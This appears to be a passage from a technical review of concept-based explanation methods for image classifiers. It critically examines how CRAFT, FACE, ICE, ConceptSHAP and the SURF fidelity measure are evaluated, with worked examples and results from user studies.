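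This agreement with known results is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a new ranking of methods would hold for photographs. The synthetic images also differ from photographs in ways that are harder to fix than a plain background. Yeh and colleagues placed each shape independently of the others, while in photographs a squirrel's head usually appears with a tail and often with grass. A method that easily separates independent shapes may merge patterns that nearly always occur together. Removing parts cleanly also depends on training the network with incomplete birds, so researchers can't apply this approach to an existing classifier.

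Failure on artificial images is therefore stronger evidence than success. If a method can't find the right part among five clearly separate ones, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a photograph. A method that succeeds may still fail on photographs, because they are a harder test.

A network may also ignore the concept that the designer put into the image. Kim and colleagues' cab classifier relied on the object even when the caption always matched the correct class. Anyone who assumed that the classifier used the caption would have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

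FunnyBirds also leaves a network some freedom in which features it uses. A given species has about a 40% chance of being the only one with its combination of tail and wings, so a network can often ignore the beak. It could also recognise a tail by its colour alone. Hesse and colleagues chose the five parts for reasons that concern people rather than networks, namely that each part has an everyday name and attaches to the body.

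Hesse and colleagues reduce this problem by removing parts and measuring how the trained network responds, instead of assuming from the dataset's design which parts matter. However, removing one part at a time assumes that each part acts separately, which they acknowledge generally need not be true of the real network. Suppose that either the beak or the tail is enough for a confident prediction. Removing only one may hardly change the logit, so both would count as unimportant, and an explanation that marked both as important would score lower. A Shapley value would divide the credit between them, but computing it would require testing many more combinations of parts.

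### Concept labels supplied by another model

Ordinary photographs rarely come with concept labels, so some researchers use another model to generate them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) examined when this works. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. The post-hoc kind freezes a trained network and trains a projection that turns its activations into concept scores. The training labels come either from a separate annotated dataset or from a vision-language model, which scores how well words match an image.

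Schmalwasser and colleagues call the projection faithful if its scores match the concepts actually present in the task's images. For example, the "yellow belly" score should track whether the bird has a yellow belly. Faithfulness usually means that an explanation reflects the original network's computation, which this definition does not cover.

High accuracy doesn't establish either kind of faithfulness. Schmalwasser and colleagues show how random projections with no meaning can reach competitive accuracy. Suppose a layer has two channels and its activations always have the form (z, 2z). The random vector (3, −1) gives the score 3z − 2z = z, which is enough to recover both channels exactly. In general, if the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random scores are almost always enough to rebuild them, and a linear final layer then gives the original prediction.

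The network g in Yeh and colleagues' completeness score also learns to rebuild activations. The proof doesn't apply directly because their threshold discards some information, but the same mechanism may help explain why the score failed a later randomisation check by Kumar and Ahuja.

A concept may look different in a separate annotated dataset than in the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result to set an upper limit on the projection's error on the task. This limit is the sum of the projection's error on the annotated images, half a measure of how much the two sets of images differ, and terms for sample size and for the error that even the best shared projection would make. To estimate the difference, they train a classifier to tell which set an image came from. If the classifier can do this easily, the concept scores are less trustworthy. However, this is only an upper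 limit, and the two sets can differ in ways that don't affect the concept.

When a vision-language model supplies the labels, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. If the model mislabels 20% of birds at random, birds with yellow bellies will still receive the label "yellow belly" far more often than other birds, and the projection can learn the right distinction given enough pictures. But if the model gives that label to every bird with a yellow head, the projection will learn to respond to yellow heads. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together.

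The same risk applies to ConEx, whose examples come from a segmentation model. ConEx computes a concept vector by averaging the activations of segments that show an attribute and subtracting the average for other attributes. Averaging largely cancels out occasional bad outlines. But if the segmentation model always included surrounding fur in its "blue eyes" segments, the fur would become part of the concept, and adding more photographs wouldn't remove it.

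## CRAFT (2023): deleting concepts inside the network and testing whether explanations help people

People may recognise every concept in an explanation and still be unable to predict the network's answer for a new image. Fel and colleagues therefore tested CRAFT by having people study its explanations and then predict the network's answers without them. They also ran the deletion test on the network's activations instead of the image, which let them remove a concept without altering any pixels.

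### Concepts from crops

CRAFT finds its concepts with NMF, as ICE does. ICE takes one activation vector from each position of the feature map, whereas CRAFT cuts random crops from the images, enlarges each to the network's input size and averages its feature map into a single vector. Fel and colleagues expect crops to cause fewer artefacts than ACE's padded segments, because many modern networks are trained on crops. They used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

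CRAFT selects images by the network's prediction instead of the true label, so a photograph misclassified as a shovel can contribute to the concepts for "shovel". This matters if the explanation is meant to cover the network's mistakes.

Fel and colleagues object that ICE would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. It's hard to see why it would, since ICE gives NMF the activation vectors without their positions.

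Averaging each crop into a single vector removes the information about where in the crop a concept occurs. CRAFT recovers the location with a heatmap for each concept, which shows how the concept score, rather than the class logit, depends on the pixels. This requires the derivative of the score, but the score has no simple formula to differentiate, because it comes from solving a small optimisation problem that finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the activations. Fel and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative of a solution without differentiating through the steps used to find it, so standard heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM can also be applied to concepts.

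As a check, Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights. The concepts for "chain saw" changed drastically and mostly grouped crops by colour. This shows that the concepts CRAFT finds in a trained network depend on what the network has learned, though they judged the difference by eye.

### Splitting a concept into smaller ones

Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, because the final layer has to separate the classes with simple weighted sums, so a concept from a late layer can mix several patterns. To separate these patterns, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept scores highest, goes back to an earlier layer, and runs NMF again on those crops alone. For example, this splits one vague concept for "parachute" into three narrower ones.

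Seventy-three volunteers, 36 of them machine learning experts, took part in experiments testing whether the sub-concepts are clearer than the original concepts. In the first experiment, they tried to pick out the one crop in a set of five that came from a different concept of the same class, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. Each person judged 15 sets from the original concepts and 15 from the sub-concepts.

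| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, original concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Sub-concept preferred to original | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement was significant for non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for experts (p = 0.18). Both groups scored far below the 99% that participants reached with ACE. An intruder from the same class is presumably harder to spot, and the scores are low enough for the test to distinguish better concepts from worse ones.

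In the second experiment, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose the group it fitted better. They chose the sub-concept about three times out of four (p < 0.001 in both participant groups). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because a smaller group that contains a crop will usually consist of images more similar to it, however the group was made. People would probably also prefer the smaller group if a program had sorted the crops by colour.

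### Sobol importance

CRAFT's importance measure comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. CRAFT multiplies each concept score by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the feature map from the reduced scores and records the resulting logit Y. It repeats this with many sets of masks. The total Sobol index of concept i is

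T_i = E[Var(Y | all masks except M_i)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the logit's variance when only concept i's mask changes, averaged over the settings of the other masks. The denominator is the logit's variance when all the masks change. A concept that the network ignores gets an index of 0.

In the first image from the ICE worked example, two concepts contributed 2 and 1 to the logit of class A. Multiplying these contributions by masks M₁ and M₂ gives the logit Y = 2M₁ + M₂. Each mask is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it has a variance of 1/12, and doubling M₁ quadruples its variance. The first concept therefore contributes 4/12 of variance and the second 1/12, for a total of 5/12, so their indices are 0.8 and 0.2.

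The first concept contributes twice as much as the second, but its index is four times as large because variance scales with the square of each coefficient. The index also omits the direction of the effect, so a user reading a bar chart of Sobol indices can't tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. If the second concept lowered the logit by 1 instead of raising it, Y would be 2M₁ − M₂ and the indices would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

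The index is most useful when concepts interact. Suppose a network responds only if two concepts occur together, so Y = M₁M₂. Each concept then has a total index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

TCAV's derivative measures the effect of only a tiny change in the activations and, according to Fel and colleagues, becomes noisier in layers further from the output. A more basic problem is that, at ResNet50's last feature map, a concept's derivative is the same for every image. Its TCAV score, the share of images with a positive derivative, can therefore only be 0 or 1. Such scores can sort concepts into two groups but can't rank them within a group.

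### Setting scores to zero

To delete a concept, Fel and colleagues set its score to zero, multiply the scores by the concept vectors and pass the result through the rest of the network. To insert concepts, they start with all scores at zero and restore them one by one. In the worked example, the scores 2 and 2 gave the rebuilt vector (2, 2, 2) and a logit of 3 for class A. Deleting the first concept changes the vector to (0, 2, 0) and lowers the logit to 1.

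CRAFT ran the deletion and insertion tests on 100,000 ImageNet images, five times with different random seeds, using a ResNet50. Deleting concepts in order of Sobol importance lowered the logit faster than deleting them in order of TCAV score, and inserting them in Sobol order raised it faster. The same held when PCA or either of two other factorisations replaced NMF. The paper shows these results as curves, without a summary number.

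The comparison is cleaner than most deletion tests because only the ranking changes, while the concepts and deletion method stay the same. However, its design favours Sobol importance, because the index measures what happens when the scores shrink towards zero and the test sets them to zero. Colin and colleagues similarly criticise deletion tests for heatmaps, arguing that these tests give better scores to methods that internally use the same replacement value as the test. The result shows that TCAV scores predict the effect of deletion less well, but it is only weak evidence that Sobol importance reflects the network's ordinary behaviour.

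The curves also start from the rebuilt feature map instead of the original, so they describe the surrogate and leave out whatever NMF did not capture. CRAFT later scored low on a fidelity measure that Kumar and Ahuja proposed as an alternative to deletion.

### FACE: fitting the concepts to the predictions

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) showed how much information NMF can lose. They used only images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the network's activations with reconstructions. For the class "train", the network then classified only 40% of the images correctly when given CRAFT's reconstructions.

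Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to NMF for changes in the prediction. In the notation used for ICE, it looks for non-negative S and P that minimise

½‖V − SP‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the set of class probabilities from the original activations and q is the set from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. The number λ controls how much the prediction counts relative to the activations. With this penalty, all the images in the test kept their correct label.

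The main comparison used 25 concepts per class. These are the results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes:

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the activations (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |

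Bhusal and colleagues report the area above the deletion curve, so a high value means accuracy collapsed early. The ConEx study uses the opposite convention. Sparsity is the Gini index of the importance scores, which is 0 if all concepts are equally important and approaches 1 if a few dominate.

ICE rebuilt the activations best but changed the predictions most, which confirms that a small error in the activations doesn't guarantee a small one in the output. FACE's KL divergence is only slightly lower than CRAFT's here, although the gap was larger on MobileNetV2 (0.221 against 0.400). Bhusal and colleagues also use Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL). For the values in the table, this limit is 0.66 for FACE and 0.69 for CRAFT, so the guarantee is nearly the same for both methods.

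The deletion and sparsity scores need to be read together. With 25 concepts, the usual Gini index can't exceed 0.96, which it reaches when one concept has all the importance. FACE reached 0.947 both for ResNet-34 on COCO, another collection of photographs, and for MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. A value that high means that, on average, a single concept held at least 84% of the importance, so deleting it will destroy the prediction. This comes close to the case Vielhaben and colleagues warned about, in which a method does well on deletion by putting the whole object into one concept.

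Bhusal and colleagues also treat disagreement with human intuition as a sign of faithfulness. For photographs that a network labels "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept shows hair, while FACE's shows facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. This may well be true, but a better test would be one that doesn't use FACE's own factorisation, such as covering the hair and then the face. They ran no user study and acknowledge that it is unknown how the new penalty affects people's understanding.

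### Learning to predict the network

The usefulness test by Colin and colleagues, in which people learn to predict the network's answers, doesn't depend on how anyone deletes a concept. The utility of an explanation method is

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

so a method that makes no difference scores 1. There were three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images, and the final score averages over them. During the test, participants could look back at the training examples, so the result depends less on memory.

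A third group saw heatmaps that mark whatever tends to catch the eye and contain no information about the network. This tested whether people pay more attention when there is something extra to look at. The group didn't benefit much, with utility scores of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three settings.

The first setting used a network that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't distinguish by overall shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins or the leaf's edge. The third used an ImageNet ResNet50 and two classes it often confuses, kit fox and red fox. In the first and third settings, participants saw equal numbers of correctly and wrongly classified images, so recognising the animal didn't help them predict the network's answer.

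Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 participants on Mechanical Turk to test six heatmap methods, then excluded those who failed their checks. Three methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves, and three with leaves. Only SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of an image, helped with both, and no method helped with the foxes.

Each method's utility was only weakly related to its score on a standard deletion test, and the relation may even have been negative. Six methods in three settings are too few to establish a trade-off between faithfulness and usefulness, but the result gives no reason to expect a better deletion score to make an explanation more helpful.

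### What CRAFT added

Fel and colleagues repeated the test with ACE, CRAFT, and a version of CRAFT that showed only the concepts for each class, without the heatmaps that locate them in individual images. The table gives utility, with average accuracy over the three rounds in brackets.

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1 (61.6%) | 1 (75.2%) | 1 (59.9%) |
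| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 (82.5%) | 1.10 (82.6%) | 0.90 (53.7%) |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 1.20 (74.0%) | 1.13 (85.0%) | 0.93 (55.6%) |
| ACE | 1.15 (71.0%) | 1.05 (78.6%) | 0.78 (47.0%) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 (84.8%) | 1.12 (84.6%) | 0.88 (52.8%) |
| CRAFT | 1.53 (94.5%) | 1.15 (86.1%) | 0.87 (52.2%) |

On images of huskies and wolves, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answers almost perfectly. The concepts alone accounted for most of the gain, and the heatmaps added nearly ten points. This is the best evidence so far that a concept explanation can teach people something true about a network, because participants had to apply what they learned to new images without help. However, the lesson was simple, since participants knew most of what they needed once they saw a crop of snow as a concept for one class.

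On the leaves, CRAFT beat SmoothGrad by about one percentage point. The CRAFT group had 32 people, each answering 21 questions, so chance could easily produce a difference that small. The version of CRAFT that showed only concepts did slightly worse than SmoothGrad.

No method helped with the foxes, and the concept methods did worse than most heatmaps. People who had seen CRAFT's explanations answered correctly about 52% of the time, little better than guessing, while people without explanations reached 60%. The explanations may have drawn attention to unhelpful details, but the groups were too small to be sure that the explanations lowered accuracy.

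Before CRAFT, Colin and colleagues had found that heatmaps help less when the regions they highlight look alike in both classes, and suspected that people need to know what the network responds to in those regions. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) describes the move to concepts as an attempt to supply this information. CRAFT supplies it in some form, but people still couldn't predict the network. Either its concepts are too coarse for two such similar animals, or the network distinguishes them by something people can't learn from five examples at a time.

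The figures for the groups without explanations and with heatmaps are identical to those in the earlier study, so Fel and colleagues evidently didn't test these groups again. This weakens the comparison, because any change in who was working on Mechanical Turk, or in how the researchers screened them, would look like an effect of the explanations. The 33-point gain with huskies and wolves is probably too large to be caused by such a change, but smaller differences are less certain. SmoothGrad's gain of 12 points in that setting was only just significant (p = 0.034), so ACE's gain of 9 points, based on 22 people, may not be real.

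### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In practice, people usually have the explanation in front of them when they decide whether to trust a prediction. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in *HIVE*, with 950 participants in 19 studies. (This is Sunnie Kim, not the Been Kim who developed TCAV.) They tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a network that arranges stored patches in a decision tree. They didn't test automatically discovered concepts, so ProtoPNet's patches are again the nearest equivalent.

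In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. For bird photographs with Grad-CAM explanations, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% and 53.6%. Participants therefore believed most of the wrong predictions with both methods.

In the second task, participants saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

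| Birds, network's prediction correct | Correct class chosen |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% |
| BagNet | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% |

When the network was wrong, accuracy fell to 26.4% for Grad-CAM and 32.0% for BagNet, so the explanations were least helpful for catching errors, which is what users most need them for.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's own similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that such fine-grained ratings are unreliable, because people differ widely when they put a number on a vague idea, and that HIVE doesn't show participants the activation values the network uses to weigh its patches. The objection weakens the correlation as evidence, but it applies less to the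 task of choosing among four predictions, where each answer is either right or wrong.

Participants nevertheless valued explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. By that standard, the accuracy that ICE's surrogate loses would be acceptable. But the people who stated this preference often couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one, so their preference isn't evidence that the explanations are worth the lost accuracy.

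### How many concepts people can use

CRAFT and FACE use 25 concepts per class, and ICE needed at least 30 to keep the loss of accuracy small. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, adapted HIVE to test whether people can use that many concepts. They divided 125 participants into four groups. Three groups saw ten photographs of places, such as bedrooms, and ticked which concepts on a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. The concepts had names, so participants didn't have to work out what a set of crops showed. A program added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible classes, and participants chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group worked from ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

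| | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct class had the highest score | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images only | – | 60.0% (chosen by participants) | 11.6 s |

People took longer and missed more concepts when they had more to check. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts would give the network's answer, so ticking every concept correctly would have given 100% in the second column. The whole shortfall comes from mistakes in recognising named objects. People would probably make more mistakes with concepts they know only from a few crops.

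Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, but the evidence for that exact limit is weak. Participants predicted about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody did the task with more than 32. The limit rests mainly on a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. The decline in participants' recognition between 8 and 32 concepts is firmer evidence for limiting the number, but FACE's fidelity still improves over much of that range. Bhusal and colleagues found that its insertion and deletion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off.

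The result for example images is more awkward for concept methods, because these images led to nearly the same accuracy in less time. The difference of about five points is small next to the variation between participants. CRAFT's usefulness test had no group that saw example images alone. People who studied CRAFT saw crops from many additional images of each class, while those without explanations saw only the training photographs. Giving another group the same number of randomly chosen crops would show how much of CRAFT's gain came from the concepts and how much from the extra pictures.

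## Surrogate Faithfulness (2025): testing the fidelity measures themselves

Most of the methods so far came with their own fidelity test, and most did well on it. Kumar and Ahuja listed these tests, from ACE's grey patches to the rebuilt feature maps of ICE and ConceptSHAP. They also included two tests from CDISCO, a 2023 method that finds concept vectors using a technique related to PCA. One test fills segments with grey and counts the classes that lose more than 80% of their accuracy, and the other sets some of the network's weights to zero. Nobody had compared these tests or checked whether they distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

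*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, by Li, Jin and colleagues, describes a similar problem for language models, where faithfulness is hard to evaluate because methods approach concepts from different perspectives and share no formal definition.

Kumar and Ahuja published their proposal, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), in the 2026 proceedings of CVPR, a large computer vision conference. SURF combines a very simple surrogate with two error measures. They tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose relative quality they already knew.

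### Three requirements

Kumar and Ahuja define an explanation as completely faithful if a surrogate can use it to reproduce the network's output for every possible input. This definition sets no limits on the surrogate, so they add requirements for the surrogate and for how outputs are compared.

Surrogate Faithfulness calls for the simplest possible surrogate because it treats the surrogate as the mental calculation that takes a person from the explanation to the prediction. In the paper's experiments, ConceptSHAP's surrogate has about a million learned parameters. A person looking at a few concepts can't repeat that calculation, so a good score may be due more to the surrogate than to the explanation.

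The surrogate should also use everything the explanation contains. Users see concepts together with their importances, but the surrogates of ICE and ConceptSHAP ignore the importances, so an explanation could rank its concepts in a misleading order without lowering its fidelity score.

Finally, the comparison should cover all the network's outputs. ICE's relative error uses only the logit of the true class, while its label fidelity and ConceptSHAP's completeness depend only on the top label.

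### A surrogate that only multiplies and adds

SURF applies to a network's final linear layer. Let h be the activation vector that enters this layer, let p_{i,k}(h) be the score of concept k for class i, and let α_{i,k} be that concept's importance. The surrogate's logit for class i is

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} · p_{i,k}(h)

plus the layer's own constant for the class. The surrogate has nothing to train.

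The final layer already has this form, since it multiplies h by a weight vector f_i for each class. Suppose f_i is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h is (2, 1). The logit is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. We can also treat the direction of f_i, (0.6, 0.8), as a concept vector with an importance of 5. The concept score is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and multiplying by 5 gives 10 again. One such concept per class reproduces the network exactly.

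ICE's surrogate would rebuild the activation vector as 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and pass it to the final layer, which again gives 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. If the explanation gave an importance of 0.5 instead of 5, SURF's surrogate would return 1, but ICE's would still return 10 because it never uses the importance.

The two surrogates differ mainly in the importances they use. SURF uses those the method supplies, while ICE's test in effect computes the correct ones itself. At ResNet50's last feature map, ICE's rebuilt logit equals the concept scores times the exact concept weights, plus a constant. This is SURF's formula with the exact weights in place of the reported importances. Kumar and Ahuja count 614,000 arithmetic operations for ICE's surrogate and 200 for theirs, with one concept per class, but multiplying the concept vectors by the class weights once, in advance, removes most of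 that gap.

### Errors in logits and in probabilities

SURF compares the network's logits y with the surrogate's logits ŷ by their mean absolute error (MAE), taken over all N test images and all C classes:

MAE = (1 / NC) Σ_x Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|

It also applies the softmax to both sets of logits and compares the resulting probabilities p and p̂ by a form of the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD):

EMD = (1 / 2N) Σ_x Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

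The EMD is the share of probability that must move between classes to turn the surrogate's output into the network's. Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the surrogate gives them (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Label fidelity is perfect because both give the first class the highest probability. The EMD is half the sum of the absolute differences (0, 0.2 and 0.2), which is 0.2, so 20% of the probability must move from the third class to the second.

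Each error measure makes up for a weakness of the other. MAE is computed on logits, which have no fixed scale, so an MAE of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. It also gives the predicted class no more weight than any other class. EMD is computed on probabilities, which have a fixed scale but depend mostly on the classes with the highest logits, so a surrogate could achieve a low EMD by reproducing only the predicted class.

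EMD is also very sensitive to the overall size of the logits. Suppose one of 101 classes has a logit of 10 and the rest have 0. The softmax gives that class a probability of 99.5%. If a surrogate halves every logit, the probability falls to 59.7% and the EMD is 0.40, even though the surrogate ranks all the classes correctly.

### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so researchers can't check a measure's scores against the right answers. Kumar and Ahuja therefore built three explanations of the same network. The first was perfect, with one concept per class taken from the final layer's weights. The second kept these concept vectors but gave them random importances, and the third used random vectors as well. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score, the second a worse score, and the third the worst.

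The network was a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet and then on Caltech-101, a smaller set of object photographs. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

| Surrogate | Explanation | Same top label | MAE | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Perfect | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | Random importances | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | All random | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | Perfect | 9.02% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
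| | Random importances | 9.02% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| | All random | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |
| SURF | Perfect | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | Random importances | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| | All random | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate gave perfect scores even when the importances were random, but it detected the random concept vectors. ConceptSHAP's surrogate agreed with the network far more often when everything was random than when the explanation was perfect. SURF's errors increased at each step, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that only SURF passes the check.

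ConceptSHAP's 97.6% shows how much information a trained surrogate can extract from meaningless concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues' finding that random projections can retain most of the information in the activations helps explain this. The surrogate used that information to predict the right label, but its logits were off by 168 on average.

The 9.02% for the perfect explanation must have a different cause, because the concept scores contained the necessary information. Each class's score was the network's own logit, apart from a constant and a scale factor, and SURF found the right label for 97.5% of the images from the same scores with random importances. Training evidently failed to find a solution that exists. A second version of the surrogate, trained to minimise the error in the logits, did no better, at 6.13%.

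The test also differed from Yeh and colleagues' original by giving the surrogate the concepts of one class at a time, rather than the scores of all concepts together. The result is good evidence that a learned surrogate can be unreliable, but weaker evidence against the original completeness score.

ICE's result has a simpler cause. Zhang and colleagues designed their test to measure how much information is lost when concepts replace the feature map, which doesn't depend on the importances. Their measure is misleading only if someone cites high fidelity as support for the importance chart shown next to the concepts.

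SURF passed the check, but its EMD rose only from 0.862 to 0.883 at the second step. The random importances lay between 0 and 1, and the relative error of the true class's logit was 0.83, which suggests that they shrank this logit to about a sixth of its original value. Shrinking the logits made the EMD almost as bad as replacing every concept with a random direction. EMD therefore can't reliably distinguish the right concepts with the wrong weights from meaningless concepts. MAE separates the two cases somewhat better, and agreement on the top label does so almost completely.

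The check covered only measures that use a surrogate on unaltered activations, so it left out deletion tests. Deletion tests use importances to set the order in which they remove concepts, and ACE's curves for random orders are in effect a similar check. A deletion test might pass such a check and still be distorted by the artificial images it creates.

Another comparison supports the requirement to score all outputs. On the perfect explanation, the ConceptSHAP surrogate that learned to minimise logit errors had a much lower MAE than the original version (0.54 against 1.97) but a higher relative error for the true class (2.15 against 1.27). Anyone who used only the relative error would have chosen the original version, even though it reproduced the logits less well overall. Kumar and Ahuja average the relative error over images, whereas ICE's original formula divides the total error by the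 total score, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

### Seven methods with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network and dataset. Each method found five concepts per class on training images, and the scores come from separate test images. The last column is the rank correlation between how the network and the surrogate rank all the classes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

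| Method | Same top label | EMD | MAE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

Predictions from ICE's concepts matched the network's label for 98.9% of the images, but 63% of the probability was assigned to the wrong classes. Even the sparse autoencoder, the best method, misplaced almost 20% (an EMD of 0.195). Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They don't set an EMD threshold for faithfulness, so the conclusion depends on their judgement that 0.195 is still a significant error.

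The randomisation check provides a baseline for the table. On the same network, the fully random explanation had an MAE of 3.17 and an EMD of 0.883. Four of the seven methods, including ICE and CRAFT, had a worse MAE than the random explanation, and CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had almost the same EMD.

CRAFT's surrogate gave the same label as the network for 90.6% of the images, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation, so its large error doesn't show that CRAFT's concepts are no better than random ones. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost any activation vector, so the random concept scores were probably close to zero. The random surrogate would then give nearly the same answer for every image. A method whose logits are on the wrong scale can have an equally large error and still carry useful information about the class.

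The second task used a MobileNetV2, a small CNN, to predict whether attributes such as glasses are present in photographs of faces. MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of the attributes, the sparse autoencoder's on 81.9% and ICE's on 76.1%. CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were close to the 50% expected by chance. CRAFT reached only 19.6%, well below chance, probably because its concept scores and importances are never negative, which makes it hard for their sum to indicate that an attribute is absent.

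In the third task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages. Its activations can be negative, which rules out ICE and CRAFT. Three more methods didn't suit the task or the network, which left CDISCO and the sparse autoencoder. CDISCO's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 32.6 years on average, and the sparse autoencoder's differed by 3.67 years. The network's estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years on average, so whether 3.67 years is a large error depends on how the user applies the estimate.

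On two further networks for the object photographs, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the chosen score. On VGG11, an older CNN, the sparse autoencoder had the lowest EMD (0.567) but agreed with the network's label on only 62.4% of the images, whereas ICE had a slightly higher EMD (0.616) and agreed on 93.7%. On Inception-V3, ICE's agreement fell to 50.3%. The sparse autoencoder again had the lowest EMD, but MCD agreed with the network's label more often.

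### Importances with the wrong units

SURF multiplies each concept's score by its importance and treats the sum of these products as a logit. This makes sense only if the importances measure how much the logit changes per unit of concept score. ICE's exact weights do, but CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance, and ConceptSHAP's values are shares of accuracy.

In the example used for Sobol importance, two concepts each had a score of 2, and their exact weights were 1 and 0.5. The logit was therefore 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The Sobol indices were 0.8 and 0.2, so SURF would compute 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2. If the second concept lowered the logit by 1 instead of raising it, the true value would be 1, but SURF would still compute 2 because the Sobol indices would be unchanged. Both errors can occur even when the concepts are right and the indices are correct as shares of variance.

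SURF therefore tests a use that Fel and colleagues didn't intend for their indices. Still, Kumar and Ahuja have identified a real gap. Even if the concept vectors are good, CRAFT's bar chart shows users only which concepts matter most, not how to calculate the class score from them.

An earlier version of the benchmark separated the two sources of error. It used 49 concepts per class and a ResNet-50 without average pooling. ICE's surrogate initially matched the network's label on 1.7% of the images. Keeping the concept vectors unchanged but fitting new importances to the network's logits raised this to 80.1% and lowered the EMD from 0.977 to 0.308. For CRAFT, agreement rose from 21.1% to 73.6%, and the EMD fell from 0.799 to 0.420. Much of the original error evidently came from the importances.

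These results don't establish that the concept vectors were good, because the experiment had no random vectors for comparison. With 49 directions per class and weights fitted to the output, meaningless directions might also have done fairly well. ICE's agreement rose from 1.7% in that version to 98.9% in the published benchmark, which shows how much the scores depend on the set-up.

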